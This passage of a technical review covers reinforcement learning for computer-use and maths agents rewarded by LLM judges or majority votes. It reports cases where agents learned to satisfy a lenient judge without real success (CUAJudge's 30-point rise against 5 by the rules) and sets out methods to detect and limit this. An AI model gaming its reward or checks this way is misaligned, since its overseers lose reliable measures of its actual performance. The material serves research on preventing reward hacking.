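The clearest recent figures for agents come from Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*. They trained small computer-use agents with GRPO on tasks from OSWorld, using either the benchmark's own rules or one of three judges as the reward. During 75 training steps, they scored every run with both the reward and the rules. The next table shows results for the agent Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three kinds of software. Each gap is the reward's pass rate minus the rules' pass rate, in percentage points.

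| Reward | Rise in the reward's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

With CUAJudge as the reward, the agent's success rate rose by 30 points as scored by CUAJudge but by only 5 as scored by the rules. CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start and much more lenient at the end, so a correction based on its initial errors would have moved the final success rate in the wrong direction.

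CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once, which may have made it easier to exploit. In a separate test with a single small model as the judge, Wan and colleagues always included the screenshot needed to judge the outcome. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%. SeekJudge reduces this problem by first writing a text summary of every step and then asking about one screenshot at a time.

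The proxy worked in SeekJudge. Across two agents and three kinds of software, average success on held-out tasks was 3.3 points higher with SeekJudge than with the rules (standard error 1.15). The rules still led to higher success on the training tasks. Each kind of software had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the agents may have learned details of the training tasks that didn't help elsewhere. SeekJudge also gives graded scores, which give some guidance even when every attempt fails.

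The method did use true outcomes, though, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 runs labelled by the same rules to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's ratings into a reward. In one setting, a formula fitted on other labelled runs still beat the rules, by 36.5% to 30.4%.

The rules are also imperfect. In another comparison, a person sided with a language model judge in 48 of its 71 disagreements with the rules. So some of the unconfirmed improvement may be real, but probably not most of CUAJudge's 25 points.

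A much simpler judge can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents on verdicts from a small model that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. They also tried correcting the reward with error rates measured on labelled runs. The table shows success on three benchmarks for agents trained separately for each operating system.

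| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict $\tilde r$ (1 or 0), replacing it with $(\tilde r - (1-q_0))/J$. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, an accepted run gets 1.33 and a rejected run gets −0.33. The average reward is then 1 for successes and 0 for failures, as it should be. But every accepted failure still gets a higher reward than every rejected success, so the correction doesn't make the judge harder to exploit. In GRPO it would have no effect, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

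Sumyk and Kosovan instead trained with PPO, a method in which the size and sign of the rewards can matter. This may explain the gain, but they report one success rate per setting without a margin of error, so some of the gain could be due to chance. They also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

Judges that reason before answering may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with non-reasoning judges scored highly with those judges but badly with a stronger one. Models trained with reasoning judges improved their scores with both their own judges and the stronger one. But the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also a language model, so tricks that fool the training judges may also work on it. The experiment also tested written responses, not agent runs.

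### Training on majority votes

When an agent is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer and that answer is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common, which widens its lead in the next vote. Attempts that reach the right answer get no reward and become rarer.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems during this kind of training. Across three models and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, performance got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The next table gives the MATH-500 results.

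| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly solved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Average accuracy rose even for Llama, which got worse on more than half of the problems, so the average alone doesn't show the damage. It rose because training made the model much more consistent on problems where its most common answer was already right.

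Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the period before this loss the extinction window. They found a warning sign that needs no labels, the flip rate, which is how often a problem's most common answer changes between training steps. The flip rate rises while several answers compete and falls when one takes over, before accuracy visibly drops. It also falls when the right answer takes over, so a fall means the vote has settled, whether or not the winning answer is right.

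The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to other common answers, and skips some updates once a disputed answer has become dominant. For Llama, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B.

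Part of the benefit for Llama may come from a weak baseline. Liao and colleagues report 61.6% on MATH-500 for the same model after ordinary majority-vote training, which is higher than the 57.3% it reached with TTRL-Guard.

Wang and colleagues distinguish majority votes that are wrong by chance from wrong majorities that more attempts can't fix, and their method addresses only the first kind. It updates the model more cautiously when the attempts disagree, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings.

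### Checks from outside the agent

Running a program can provide evidence beyond what the agent's own votes can provide. When Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to answers confirmed by a program, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the hard AIME 2024 problems from 7.7% to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% after training with ordinary votes. On the easier MATH-500, the two kinds of vote differed by only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

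Training with a reward model can greatly reduce accuracy on tasks that a program could have checked. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of maths, programming, translation and conversation. With one well-regarded reward model, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With RLAR, a system that chooses a suitable reward model or writes a checking program for each kind of task, accuracy rose to 73.6%. Accuracy also fell, to 42.4%, when the maths reward was an exact comparison with the right answer, so the differences don't reflect reward quality alone. RLAR also had reference answers, which most agent tasks lack.

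The equivalent for agents is a judge that inspects the environment, such as VAGEN, the verifier introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026). *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that such read-only checks raised verdict accuracy on a corrected version of OSWorld from 84.7% to 92.9%.

A stricter verifier also raises the ceiling on selection. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the false positive rates of 1% and 8% that Rosset and colleagues measured for the Universal Verifier give ceilings of about 95% and 68%. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the ceilings fall to 78% and 31%, so many accepted runs are still failures at the 8% rate. Strictness also increases the number of attempts needed, because the verifier rejects about three in ten successes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 20% agent would need about seven attempts per acceptance, compared with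 three for the judge in the first row of the earlier table.

These rates come from a fixed set of runs and could rise if an agent trained on the verifier's scores. One response is to keep updating the judge as the agent's behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which does this by training its reward model on the agent's recent runs. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable during long training is still an open problem.

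### Outcomes that training never uses

A developer can check whether an improvement is real by measuring true outcomes on tasks not used in training. If the judge's pass rate on these tasks rises much faster than the true success rate, the agent is learning to satisfy the judge.

The number of different tasks matters more than the number of runs for estimating a judge's false positive rate. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs about 59 tasks the agent truly failed, with no false acceptances among them, to show that the rate is at most 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in 59 tasks would be just under 5%. Repeated runs of one task don't count separately, because the judge tends to make the same mistake on all of them. In one of the paper's tests, four false acceptances came from the same task, and counting tasks instead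 of runs raised the upper limit for the false positive rate from 0.20 to about 0.37.

The judge also needs to be tested on held-out data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same prompt, it agreed 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

If developers use the true outcomes to decide when to stop training or which version to release, the chosen version's score on those outcomes is likely to be too high again, even though every label is correct. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* recommends choosing versions by the lower end of their confidence intervals and reporting results on separate tasks that never influenced the choice. AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark for changes to training algorithms, applies a similar separation by testing each change in fresh runs with a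 fixed, hidden evaluator.
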